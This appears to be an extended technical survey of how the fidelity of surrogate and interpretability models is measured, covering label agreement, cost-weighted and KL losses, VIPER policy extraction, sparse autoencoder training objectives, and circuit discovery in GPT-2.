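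Both methods also derive their distances from the teacher's internals. Lv and colleagues use its representations of images, and Na and colleagues use its numerical representations of words. Their students therefore had information that was unavailable to the KL students and is unavailable to an analyst who sees only a black box's predictions. For a readable surrogate, the distances would have to come from the outcomes, such as the order of the grades, or from the analyst's judgement about which confusions matter.

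## What if only the black box's decisions matter?

People use many black boxes to make decisions, such as whether to hide a comment or refer a patient to a specialist. If they act only on the decision, errors in the surrogate's probabilities are harmless as long as the surrogate leads to the same decision as the black box. Some measures therefore compare only the two models' decisions.

### Label agreement

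The simplest such measure is label agreement, which Craven and Shavlik used for TREPAN in 1996. It needs only the class that the black box picks, so it works even when the black box returns no probabilities. TREPAN also uses it to decide where to grow the tree. For each leaf $n$, it computes

$$\text{reach}(n)\times\big(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\big)$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is the label agreement among them. The product is the leaf's contribution to the total disagreement, and TREPAN splits the leaf with the largest one. A leaf that receives 40% of the inputs and agrees with the network on 95% of them scores 0.020. TREPAN would split it before a leaf that receives 4% and agrees on only 60%, which scores 0.016. Because Craven and Shavlik limited the tree's size, a small region that the tree copies badly may never get its split.

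*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025) reviews 362 papers that proposed ways of evaluating explanations. It lists 34 that compare a surrogate's outputs with the black box's, citing 22 of them for accuracy, squared error and similar scores, and two for a group of similarity measures that includes KL divergence. The review doesn't separate label agreement from squared error, and it leaves out papers that only reuse an existing metric, so it can't show how often analysts use each one. But it suggests that KL is much rarer as a reported fidelity score than as a fitting loss.

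"Fidelity" can also mean different things within one paper. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) uses label agreement for classifiers and one minus the average relative error for numerical predictions. Under the second definition, a surrogate scores 0.97 if it predicts 310 where the black box predicts 300, and 0.83 if it predicts 60 where the black box predicts 50.

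Label agreement ignores differences in confidence. A surrogate that gives 0.51 to each comment the black box scores at 0.99 agrees with it perfectly. A surrogate can also copy every decision and still score only moderately well on squared error. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the black box gives a spam probability of 0 below zero and 1 above it. The best straight line is $0.5+0.75x$. It crosses 0.5 where the black box switches, so label agreement is 100%, but the line accounts for only 75% of the variance in the black box's output.

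Some published comparisons are hard to interpret because they use different measures for different surrogates. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) fits a surrogate to the black box's labels near the point where they change. The paper reports high label agreement for this surrogate, whereas LIME's surrogate accounts for only 21.7% of the variance in the class probabilities. The two figures also come from different samples of inputs, so they don't show which surrogate copies the black box's decisions better.

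### Rare classes

Suppose a black box labels 10 of 1,000 comments "threatening". A surrogate that never uses that label but copies all the others has a label agreement of 99%. Per-class fidelity, which measures label agreement separately for each class, is 0% for "threatening" and 100% for the rest. Dembinsky and colleagues credit this remedy for imbalanced data to Moradi and Samwald (2021), who group the inputs either by their true labels or by the black box's predictions. Grouping by predictions is the natural choice for judging how well a surrogate copies the black box.

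Per-class fidelity can also miss a surrogate that predicts a rare class too often. If a surrogate labels 50 comments "threatening", including the ten that the black box labels that way, it scores 100% on that class and still 96% on the others, although four out of five of its "threatening" labels don't match the black box's. An analyst should therefore also report how often the surrogate's rare-class predictions match the black box's.

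Average fidelity can hide low fidelity for some groups of people, as well as for some classes. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found significant fidelity gaps between subgroups of the data, for both local and global surrogates. Oversampling the rarer label left gaps of a similar size, so class imbalance alone doesn't explain them.

### A referral threshold of 0.20

Consider a clinic that refers a patient when the predicted probability of disease exceeds 0.20.

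| | Black box | Surrogate | Forward KL | Squared error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.034 | 0.01 | Reversed |
| Patient B | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.144 | 0.04 | Unchanged |

KL and squared error are both about four times as large for patient B, whose treatment doesn't change, as for patient A. Ordinary label agreement also misses the reversal, because both of patient A's probabilities are below 0.5 and so the top class is "healthy" in both cases. The analyst has to compute the labels at the clinic's threshold to detect it.

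A threshold of 0.20 also implies that missing a case is four times as bad as a needless referral, so we can assign a loss of 4 to a missed case and 1 to a needless referral. For patient A, the black box's probability of 0.25 gives an expected loss of $0.75\times1=0.75$ for referring and $0.25\times4=1.00$ for not referring. Following the surrogate therefore increases the expected loss by 0.25.

For a general threshold $t$, costs of $t$ for a needless referral and $1-t$ for a missed case make the extra cost of a wrong decision $|p-t|$, as with the moderator's review threshold. The loss from using the surrogate's probability $q$ is therefore

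$$L_t(p,q)=\begin{cases}|p-t| & \text{if } p \text{ and } q \text{ lie on opposite sides of } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This gives 0.05 for patient A (the same 0.25 on a scale five times smaller) and 0 for patient B. With more actions or classes, let $C(a,k)$ be the cost of action $a$ when the true class is $k$, and let $a_p$ and $a_q$ be the cheapest actions according to the black box and the surrogate:

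$$L(p,q)=\sum_k p_k\big[C(a_q,k)-C(a_p,k)\big]$$

Cost-weighted fidelity and label agreement can rank two surrogates in opposite orders, even when both measures use the right threshold. Among 100 patients, one surrogate might reverse ten decisions, all for patients at 0.21, while another might reverse a single decision, for a patient at 0.90. The first has lower label agreement (90% versus 99%) but also a lower total cost (0.10 versus 0.70).

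To fit a surrogate with this loss, the analyst labels each input with the black box's decision, weights it by $|p-t|$, and looks for the surrogate whose errors have the smallest total weight. The weights require the black box's probabilities, and if those are overconfident, the weights will not match the actual harm of a mistake.

### VIPER and the cost of a wrong move

A control policy picks an action in each state of a changing environment, such as moving a paddle up or down in the video game Pong. Most wrong actions do little harm, but a few are disastrous. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER, which fits a decision tree to a neural network's policy. They wanted software to be able to check that the trees were safe, whether or not a person could read them.

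Let $V(s)$ be the future reward that the network's policy earns from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the reward from taking action $a$ first and following the policy afterwards. A tree that chooses action $\pi(s)$ gives up

$$\ell(s,\pi)=V(s)-Q(s,\pi(s))$$

This is the clinic's loss with rewards in place of costs. Bastani and colleagues prove that averaging this loss over the states the tree visits and multiplying by the number of steps gives exactly the total reward the tree loses compared with the network.

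They also show that label agreement can rank policies badly. In a version of their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor that extends nine positions each way. The best policy walks left for eight steps and then turns down through an exit, for a reward of 30. A policy that always goes left matches the best policy on nine of its ten moves, but it misses the exit and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right matches on one of its ten moves, but it reaches a separate reward of 29.5.

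VIPER first runs the network and records its states and actions. It samples these records in proportion to $V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$, the expected return lost by taking the worst action in each state. It then grows a tree on the sample with CART, a standard greedy algorithm. Next, it runs the tree, labels the states the tree reaches with the network's actions, adds them to the data, and repeats. This loop matters because the tree's mistakes lead it into states that the network may never visit. Finally, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

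With two actions, the loss from the worst action equals the loss from disagreeing with the black box. With more than two, it is only an upper limit on that loss, so VIPER can put too much weight on a state where one action is disastrous but the tree's likely mistake is harmless.

The baseline on Pong was DAGGER, an earlier algorithm that runs a similar loop but counts all disagreements equally. The table shows the size of the smallest tree that reached each score.

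| Pong score (maximum 21) | VIPER, nodes | DAGGER, nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Both methods fitted trees to the same network, so this is unusually direct evidence that the loss affects how complex a surrogate has to be, though it comes from only one game. Bastani and colleagues think this is probably because VIPER prioritises the critical states. A tree with three nodes was enough for a perfect score at balancing a pole on a cart. But for a simulated running robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes to earn a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189, and was too large for anyone to read.

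A perfect average score didn't rule out rare failures. In a simplified Pong, VIPER's 31-node tree played perfectly in testing. A verification program then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. The original network didn't fail in that case. Adding one node to the top of the tree fixed this, and the program proved that the repaired tree never loses.

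When a network outputs action probabilities instead of $Q$-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability as the $Q$-value. A state's weight then depends on how much more probable the network's most likely action is than its least likely one. This measures the network's confidence, which tracks the reward lost by a wrong action only if the network is more confident in states where a wrong action loses more.

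*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents acting together. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) confirms that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAGGER's, but shows that they don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

### KL divergence on sharpened values

KL can also be adapted to match the black box's decisions. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained student networks to copy teacher networks that play Atari games and have the same architecture. The teacher outputs a $Q$-value for every action and takes the action with the highest value. The researchers compared three losses: squared error on the $Q$-values, the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's best action, and forward KL after a softmax.

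| Game | Teacher's score | Squared error | Likelihood of best action | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 303.9 | 102.9 | 235.9 | **287.8** |
| Freeway | 25.8 | 25.7 | 26.2 | **26.7** |
| Pong | 16.2 | 15.3 | 15.4 | **16.3** |
| Q*bert | 4,589.8 | 5,607.3 | 6,773.5 | **7,112.8** |

Rusu and colleagues attribute squared error's poor results to the small differences in $Q$-value that often decide an action. If the teacher's values for two actions are 10.00 and 10.02, a student that swaps them picks the wrong action with a squared error of only 0.0008. If the student outputs 12.00 and 12.02 instead, it picks the right action, but its squared error is 8.

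Their KL loss magnifies such differences by dividing the teacher's values, but not the student's, by a temperature of 0.01. The softmax then turns 10.00 and 10.02 into probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, where a temperature of 1 would give 0.495 and 0.505. Values that are almost tied still get similar probabilities, so 10.000 and 10.001 become 0.475 and 0.525. Training on the best action alone would instead assign the second of these a probability of 1, which could amplify noise in the teacher's values.

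However, sharpening soon pushes the probabilities close to 0 or 1. In a state where two actions differ in value by 0.1, the better one gets a probability of 0.99995, and in a state where they differ by 5, it gets practically 1. A student that gives both actions equal probability has a KL of about 0.69 in both states, although the wrong action loses 50 times as much value in the second. VIPER's weights would preserve that difference.

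The experiment doesn't show whether KL itself caused the gain, because it didn't test squared error on the sharpened probabilities. It also used the same four games to set the losses' parameters and to compare the losses. As in most distillation studies, the scores measure performance rather than fidelity. The best Q*bert student, for example, outscored its teacher by 55%.

Low-temperature KL is still used. *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2022) applies it to a student designed to be interpretable, and notes that more recent studies got better results by gathering states with the student's own policy and occasional random actions. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) also sharpens only the teacher's values. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*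 (2023) lists the same three losses as the common choices. The direction of KL is less settled. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls KL the more common choice for policies that pick actions at random, but writes it as reverse KL.

### The case against decision-only measures

Decision-only measures are hard to minimise. A small change in a surrogate's weights usually flips no decision, so the loss doesn't change and gradient descent has no direction to follow. Even TREPAN and VIPER don't minimise disagreement directly. TREPAN chooses its splits by gain ratio, an entropy-based measure, and VIPER relies on CART.

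Vidal and Ferry describe an exact method called SLIM, an integer program that finds a scoring system with small whole-number weights by minimising the number of errors plus a penalty for each feature used. Other exact solvers find the best decision tree of a given size. An analyst could run either kind on the black box's decisions, but the computation grows quickly with the number of features and possible split points.

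A surrogate for a tree ensemble can even be required to match its decision on every input. The "faithful pruning" of Emine and colleagues (2025), which Vidal and Ferry also describe, removes and reweights trees while a solver searches for any input on which the smaller ensemble picks a different class. Each counterexample becomes a new constraint. Two methods from 2026 relax the requirement to allow more compression. One requires agreement only on plausible inputs, and the other only on plausible inputs where the original ensemble is confident. The second resembles cost weighting, since it tolerates disagreement where the original has little confidence. These methods need access to the ensemble's trees, and the ensembles they produce may still be too large to read.

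Another difficulty is that many surrogates have the same loss. Doubling all of a logistic surrogate's log-odds, measured from the clinic's threshold, changes no decision. The loss therefore can't determine how large the weights should be, so a weight of 4 in one surrogate doesn't necessarily mean a stronger effect than a weight of 2 in another.

The measure also depends on a single threshold. Suppose the black box gives a third patient 0.12 and the surrogate gives 0.05. Both scores are below a threshold of 0.20, so neither leads to a referral and the loss is zero. If the clinic hires more specialists and lowers its threshold to 0.10, only the black box's score leads to a referral. The surrogate was not penalized for this disagreement when it was fitted.

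Averaging $L_t$ over a range of plausible thresholds is a compromise. With thresholds spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.30, patient A's loss is

$$\frac{1}{0.2}\int_{0.15}^{0.25}(0.25-t)\,dt=0.025$$

and patient B's is still zero. The third patient's is 0.001, because only thresholds between 0.10 and 0.12 separate the two models. Inside the range this loss behaves like squared error, so it gives gradient descent a direction, and outside the range it ignores differences that no plausible threshold would turn into a different decision.

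An analyst can also fit the surrogate by KL divergence or squared error and use the decision-based measure only to check it on new inputs. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a metric may stop being a reliable check once the fitting procedure has optimised it, and using separate measures for fitting and checking avoids that problem.

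## Should tools that interpret language models match activations or outputs?

So far the surrogate has replaced a whole black box, and the analyst has seen only the black box's outputs. Anyone who has a language model's weights can also read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to make a prediction. Researchers therefore often replace one part of the model with an interpretable substitute and leave the rest unchanged. They can fit the substitute to the original part's activations, usually by squared error, or to the original model's predictions, usually by KL divergence.

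### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, it represents the token as a list of numbers called activations. GPT-2 small, an old 124-million-parameter model still used in research, has 768 activations per token. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, apparently because the network represents more features than it has activations and spreads each feature over many of them.

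A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the list $a$ as a weighted sum of a few directions:

$$c=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wa+b),\qquad \hat a=b'+\sum_i c_i\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one learned feature, and $c_i$ is the feature's strength on this token. ReLU sets negative values to zero. An SAE has many more features than activations, but only a small fraction are active on any one token. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text on which it is active.

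Standard training minimises

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\varphi\sum_i c_i$$

The first term is squared error on the activations, and the second is a complexity penalty that pushes most of the strengths to zero.

Squared error weights all activations equally, even though the later layers depend on some more than others. Suppose a model's activations for a token are 10 and 1. The later layers compute the log-odds of one next word over another as 0.01 times the first number plus 3 times the second, which gives 3.1, or a probability of 0.957. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that can use only one feature has to replace one of the numbers with zero. Dropping the 10 gives a squared error of 100 and a forward KL of 0.0002. Dropping the 1 gives a squared error of 1 and a forward KL of 0.47. An SAE trained to minimize squared error therefore keeps the 10, which hardly affects the prediction.

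### Training on the model's outputs

To avoid this problem, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to match the model's outputs. They replaced $a$ with $\hat a$, ran the remaining layers as usual, and minimised the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the original ones, plus the same penalty. They kept the language model's weights fixed, whereas an earlier method that trained a similar dictionary end to end had changed them too.

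They judged each SAE by its cross-entropy increase, which is how much worse the model predicts real text with the SAE in place. GPT-2 small had a cross-entropy of 3.139 per token on their test text. An increase of 0.145 means the probability it gives to the actual next token falls by a geometric average of 13.5%.

Cross-entropy increase is close to forward KL, but not the same. If $r_k$ is the true frequency of token $k$ in a given context, the increase is

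$$\sum_k r_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where $p$ is the original model's distribution and $q$ is the distribution with the SAE inserted. This equals forward KL only if the original model's probabilities are the true frequencies. Suppose a word follows 70% of the time, the original model gives it 0.6, and the model with the SAE gives it 0.7. Forward KL is 0.023, but the cross-entropy "increase" is −0.022, so the SAE gets credit for correcting the model it is meant to explain. The metric measures accuracy rather than fidelity, although an SAE that damages the model will usually do badly on both.

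Braun and colleagues compared in detail three SAEs with similar increases, all inserted at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The third used a combined loss that also penalises squared error at later layers.

| Training loss | Active features per token | Features in use over the whole dataset | Cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
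| KL and squared error at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At layers 2 and 10, KL training also needed fewer than half as many active features as squared error for a roughly similar increase. For layer 6 SAEs with about 40 active features per token, the increase was smaller with KL (0.099) than with squared error (0.228).

KL training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as squared-error training. More computation would not have brought the squared-error SAEs up to the level of the KL-trained ones, since neither a larger dictionary nor twice as much training data noticeably improved the squared-error SAEs.

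The comparison favours KL to some extent, because cross-entropy increase is close to the KL loss. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a good explanation should account for the model's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. They also tested the features in a way that neither loss optimises. One language model wrote a description of each feature from examples, and another used the description to predict where the feature would be active. SAEs trained with the combined loss did as well as squared-error SAEs of similar sparsity. When the two had similar cross-entropy increases, the combined loss did better at layers 2 and 6, with no significant difference at layer 10. Supplementary tests on subject-verb agreement were inconclusive.

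### Which direction of KL?

The paper writes its loss as $KL(\hat y,y)$, where $\hat y$ is the output with the SAE inserted. In the usual mathematical order, which averages under the first distribution, this is reverse KL. But PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, uses the opposite order. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how `F.kl_div(x, t)` takes log-probabilities first and a target second, and computes $t(\log t-x)$. This averages under the second argument, so if the paper follows PyTorch's order, its loss is forward KL.

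The documentation of Braun and colleagues' code library, *e2e_sae*, lists the term as "final model kl_divergence" without specifying a direction. Anyone reusing such code can check the direction with the two distributions from the start of the report. With (0.9, 0.1) as the original and (0.6, 0.4) as the replacement, forward KL is 0.226 and reverse KL is 0.311.

The direction of the KL divergence could affect which features the SAE learns. Forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when the two output distributions almost match, but an SAE that raises cross-entropy by 0.14 may not be close enough for this to hold. In that case, reverse KL would penalize an SAE only slightly for losing some of the model's less likely continuations.

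### Same outputs, different path

An SAE trained only to match a model's outputs can reproduce them with activations that differ from the original model's. For example, if the later layers use only the sum of two activations, replacing 2 and 1 with 0 and 3 leaves the prediction unchanged, so the KL divergence between the outputs is zero even though the squared error between the activations is 8.

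Braun and colleagues found something like this in GPT-2 small. The SAE trained on KL alone reproduced the original model's activations with much larger errors at the layers after the SAE than the one trained on squared error, although both increased cross-entropy by almost the same amount. When they repeated the KL training from a different random start, the SAE learned quite different features. Many different dictionaries apparently give nearly the same outputs, so KL alone doesn't determine which one a researcher interprets.

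The combined loss is meant to prevent this:

$$\mathrm{KL}+\varphi\sum_i c_i+\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat a^{(k)}-a^{(k)}\rVert^2$$

Here $l$ is the layer with the SAE, $L$ is the number of layers, $a^{(k)}$ is the activation at layer $k$ without the SAE, and $\hat a^{(k)}$ is the activation there with it. The sum starts one layer after the SAE, so the SAE can still drop information that the later layers don't use.

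In the later layers, the resulting errors were nearly as small as those of the squared-error SAE, and the features were similar across random starts. The SAE needed more active features than under KL alone, but only about half as many as under squared error. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that matching intermediate activations may bring back some features that matter little for the prediction.

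### What a short period of KL training can fix

KL training is slow partly because every step runs the language model. With squared error, researchers can run the model only up to the layer they are studying, collect the activations once, shuffle them and train many SAEs on them. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimates that for six SAEs at a model's middle layer, KL training could multiply the compute needed to collect activations by up to 48.

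Karvonen instead trained SAEs on squared error and added KL only for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5% to 10% of a typical training run. This reduced the cross-entropy increase by 20% to 50%. The two terms can differ in size by a factor of 50 to 1,000, so Karvonen rescaled the KL term at every step to match the squared error. Like Braun and colleagues, Karvonen writes the KL term with the modified model first.

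On Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, the short version did at least as well as training on both losses from start to finish when 40, 80 or 160 features were active per token, and it took about half as long. It did worse with 20 active features, where the SAE hadn't finished converging. Dropping squared error from the final stage and fine-tuning on KL alone gave practically the same cross-entropy but a much larger squared error.

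Adding small trainable adapters to the language model around the SAE also reduced the cross-entropy increase on its own, as did putting a small linear correction after the SAE. Combining these repairs with fine-tuning added little, so all three probably correct the same error. When Karvonen restricted the fine-tuning to a rank-2 change, which can alter the output of each of the SAE's weight matrices along only two directions, it still gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning.

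These results suggest that minimizing squared error leaves two kinds of error. One is a simple distortion that many tokens share. The SAE has roughly the right features, but its output is slightly off in directions that the later layers are sensitive to, and a small correction fixes much of this. One known candidate is shrinkage, in which a penalty on feature strengths makes them systematically too small. But shrinkage can't explain the rank-2 result, because that SAE had no such penalty. It enforced sparsity by keeping the 80 largest strengths and setting the rest to zero.

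The other kind of error is what remains after fine-tuning, at least half of the original cross-entropy increase. Part of it presumably comes from describing each token with so few features, and no choice of loss can remove that part.

A smaller cross-entropy increase didn't consistently make the features more useful. Karvonen tested the SAEs on SAEBench, a collection of interpretability benchmarks. For SAEs with a penalty on feature strengths, fine-tuning improved the scores on two tests. One measures whether single features correspond to known concepts. The other measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its location, without altering others, such as its language. But these SAEs became worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. SAEs that keep a fixed number of features showed smaller changes. They got better at removing the correlation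 and worse at changing one fact at a time.

SAEs trained on both losses throughout scored lower on several of these tests than those trained mainly on squared error, despite similar cross-entropy. Karvonen suggests that the cause may be the order of the data, since KL training can't shuffle tokens from different texts. However, the squared-error SAEs in that comparison were trained on data in the same order, so this explanation works only if unshuffled data harm KL training more than squared-error training. Karvonen also suggests that the end-to-end features may be closer to the model's real computation but harder to interpret with current tests. The benchmarks can't distinguish between these explanations.

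### Bridging losses and later methods

Replacing many layers at once can hide errors, because a later replacement can compensate for an earlier one's mistakes. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) address this with a third kind of loss in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it imitates a computation within a layer rather than a list of activations. It takes the input to the layer's MLP, which processes each token separately, and predicts the MLP's output.

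Hu and colleagues studied what changes when a language model learns to reason at length. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on the outputs of a reasoning model. At each of the 28 layers, they replaced the trained version's MLP with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's original MLP plus a transcoder "adapter", so the adapter had to learn only the difference that training made. They trained the adapters to minimise the KL divergence between the final outputs, the squared error on each layer's activations relative to their size, and the bridging losses.

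A bridging loss is calculated by starting a run in one model and finishing it in the other. One version starts with the replacement layers, switches to the reasoning model's own layers, and compares the final prediction with the reasoning model's by KL. The other version starts with the reasoning model and switches to the replacement. With 28 layers, there are about 268 million ways to mix the two models, and the bridging losses cover only those with a single switch.

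When Hu and colleagues trained an adapter without the bridging losses, its squared error stayed low, but KL rose substantially when they replaced only some layers. So small activation errors can have large effects when other layers process them. With the bridging losses, replacing some layers always gave a lower KL than replacing all of them, as one would expect if each adapter imitates its own layer instead of correcting the others.

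The replacement was also fairly accurate. Its top next-token prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 9.2% to 13.6% of tokens, depending on how many features were active, compared with 28.5% for the original MLPs without adapters. On mathematics and science benchmarks, the adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training.

Hu and colleagues then traced hesitation words such as "wait" to 2.4% of the adapter features. Removing these features from the replacement shortened its answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the reasoning model itself also shortened its answers, with a slight loss of accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a low KL, because this explanation predicted the effect of intervening on the original model.

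Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, use KL and squared error at different depths. At the last layer, they minimise forward KL, and their notation makes the direction clear. They then work backwards, using squared error to train each earlier layer's features to predict those of the next layer. Only the last layer needs the output loss, so training takes about 1.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE and less than half as long as with Braun and colleagues' method.

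Features in neighbouring layers corresponded more closely with this method than with seven others, but the training objective rewards almost exactly this correspondence. Kaneko and colleagues therefore give more weight to experiments in which they change or remove features. When they compare how well features steer a model's sentiment or truthfulness, they choose steering strengths that shift the output distribution by the same amount. Otherwise, a method could appear better just because it changed the outputs more.

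### Testing a circuit

Researchers also try to find circuits, the parts of a language model that produce particular behaviours. A circuit consists of a few of the model's components, such as attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the connections between them, called edges. The surrogate here is the model with every edge outside the circuit disabled, and its complexity is the number of edges that remain.

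A standard example is a sentence about John and Mary going to a store that stops after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 small continues it with "John". Researchers have usually measured this behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary". Forward KL compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the two measures can disagree, and it groups all tokens other than "John" and "Mary" into one class.

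| | John | Mary | Other | Logit difference | Forward KL from full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.79 | |
| Circuit A | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 1.79 | 1.27 |
| Circuit B | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.71 | 0.06 |

Circuit A has the same logit difference as the full model, although it hardly ever produces either name. That is acceptable if the researcher only wants to know how the model chooses between the names, because the components that make it produce a name at all are then irrelevant. KL counts those components as part of the behaviour. Circuit B has a larger logit difference than the full model. A test that only rewards a high logit difference would rank it above Circuit A, whereas KL penalises the change.

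Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that the choice of metric changes the circuit. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output, disabling one edge at a time by replacing the value it carries with the value from a similar prompt that doesn't call for the behaviour. If the forward KL from the full model rises by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. For a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

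On the John-and-Mary task, ACDC matched the circuit from earlier research less closely when it used the logit difference instead of KL. The earlier researchers had also used the logit difference, so their circuit probably wasn't biased towards KL. With the logit difference, ACDC also missed the "negative" heads, which lower the score for the right answer. Removing one makes the model look better at the task, as in circuit B. With KL, ACDC found these heads, but only at very small thresholds.

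The ranking changed on another task, in which a small model has to name the next argument in a Python function's documentation. ACDC performed well there with the task's own metric. This may be because KL also depends on edges that help with other aspects of the prediction. On a third task, repeating a sequence from earlier in the text, circuits found using KL gave similar results whether Conmy and colleagues scored them by KL or by the task's own loss.

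Conmy and colleagues point out that the reference circuits in these comparisons come from people, who may have included unnecessary edges and missed important ones. A mismatch with a reference circuit, such as the 1,041-edge circuit for John and Mary, therefore isn't always a mistake by the algorithm.

The threshold for keeping a component matters as well as the metric. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a smaller model distilled from it, on continuing a sequence of numerals. It keeps a component in a model's circuit if removing that component lowers the logit difference by at least 20%. Each circuit alone preserved about 80% of its model's logit difference. Removing the circuit lowered the difference from 6.12 to −0.28 in GPT-2 and from 3.75 to −0.31 in DistilGPT2, so the circuits are necessary for the task.

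But the same percentage loss in logit difference changes GPT-2's predictions more than DistilGPT2's. GPT-2's logit difference of 6.12 makes the right token 455 times as likely as the wrong one. Its circuit loses 19% of that difference, which reduces the ratio to 142, a factor of about 3. In DistilGPT2, a loss of about 20% reduces the ratio from 43 to 20, a factor of about 2. A relative threshold on the logit difference therefore allows a larger change in the probability ratio for the more confident model.

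The choice of training loss also affects circuits built from SAE features. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct enters the circuit as an uninterpretable "error node". Karvonen notes that this node is often among the largest contributors to the behaviour, and expects KL fine-tuning to make it smaller, but didn't test this on circuits.

### Rounding errors in small KL scores

When researchers use KL to score single edges, rounding errors can distort the scores, because most edges hardly matter and their scores are tiny. If disabling an edge changes each token's probability by about 0.1%, up or down, KL is roughly $\frac12\times0.001^2$, or 0.0000005. The computer gets this number by adding positive and negative terms that nearly cancel and whose sizes add up to about 2,000 times as much. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds each number by up to 0.000006%, which is enough to cause an error of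 around 10% in the result.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-2 models, counting a score as wrong if it was negative or more than 10% off.

| Task and model | Wrong scores, 32-bit | Top 1,000 edges correct, 32-bit | Top 1,000 edges correct, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, GPT-2 small | 19% | 100% | 96% |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | 46% | 100% | 70% |
| John and Mary, GPT-2 medium | 59% | 100% | 38% |

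In 32-bit arithmetic, the errors affect only which minor edges pass a low threshold. This still matters for the negative heads, which ACDC recovered only at very small thresholds. In 16-bit arithmetic, which researchers use to save memory, even the list of the most important edges can be mostly wrong. Setting negative scores to zero, the usual advice, only hides the problem, because many wrong scores are positive. Yang and colleagues instead compute KL directly from the two sets of logits, as a sum of terms that can't be negative. This left no wrong scores in 32-bit arithmetic and recovered at least 99.9% of the top 1,000 edges in 16-bit arithmetic.

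## Does a small divergence show that the explanation is right?

People who read a surrogate usually want to know why the black box gives the outputs it does. A small divergence shows only that the two models' outputs are close on average over one set of inputs. The outputs can be close for reasons other than the surrogate explaining the black box correctly, and researchers have looked for such reasons in several experiments.

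### Agreement without imitation

Two accurate models agree on most inputs even if neither was trained to imitate the other. If two spam filters each classify 90% of comments correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on 82%, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. The real figure is usually higher, since filters often misclassify the same comments.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, by Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, illustrates the problem using three separately trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%. The 75% model agrees more because it is right more often, not because it is a better copy.

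To separate copying from accuracy, Stanton and colleagues used the same procedure to distill one student from the teacher they were studying and another from an independently trained teacher. They then measured how closely each student matched the first teacher. The first student's match is evidence of copying only to the extent that it was closer than the second's, and the difference was often small.

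*Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) reports that a student distilled with KL divergence agreed with its teacher on 81.2% of ImageNet photographs. The same network trained without the teacher already agreed with it on 76.8%.

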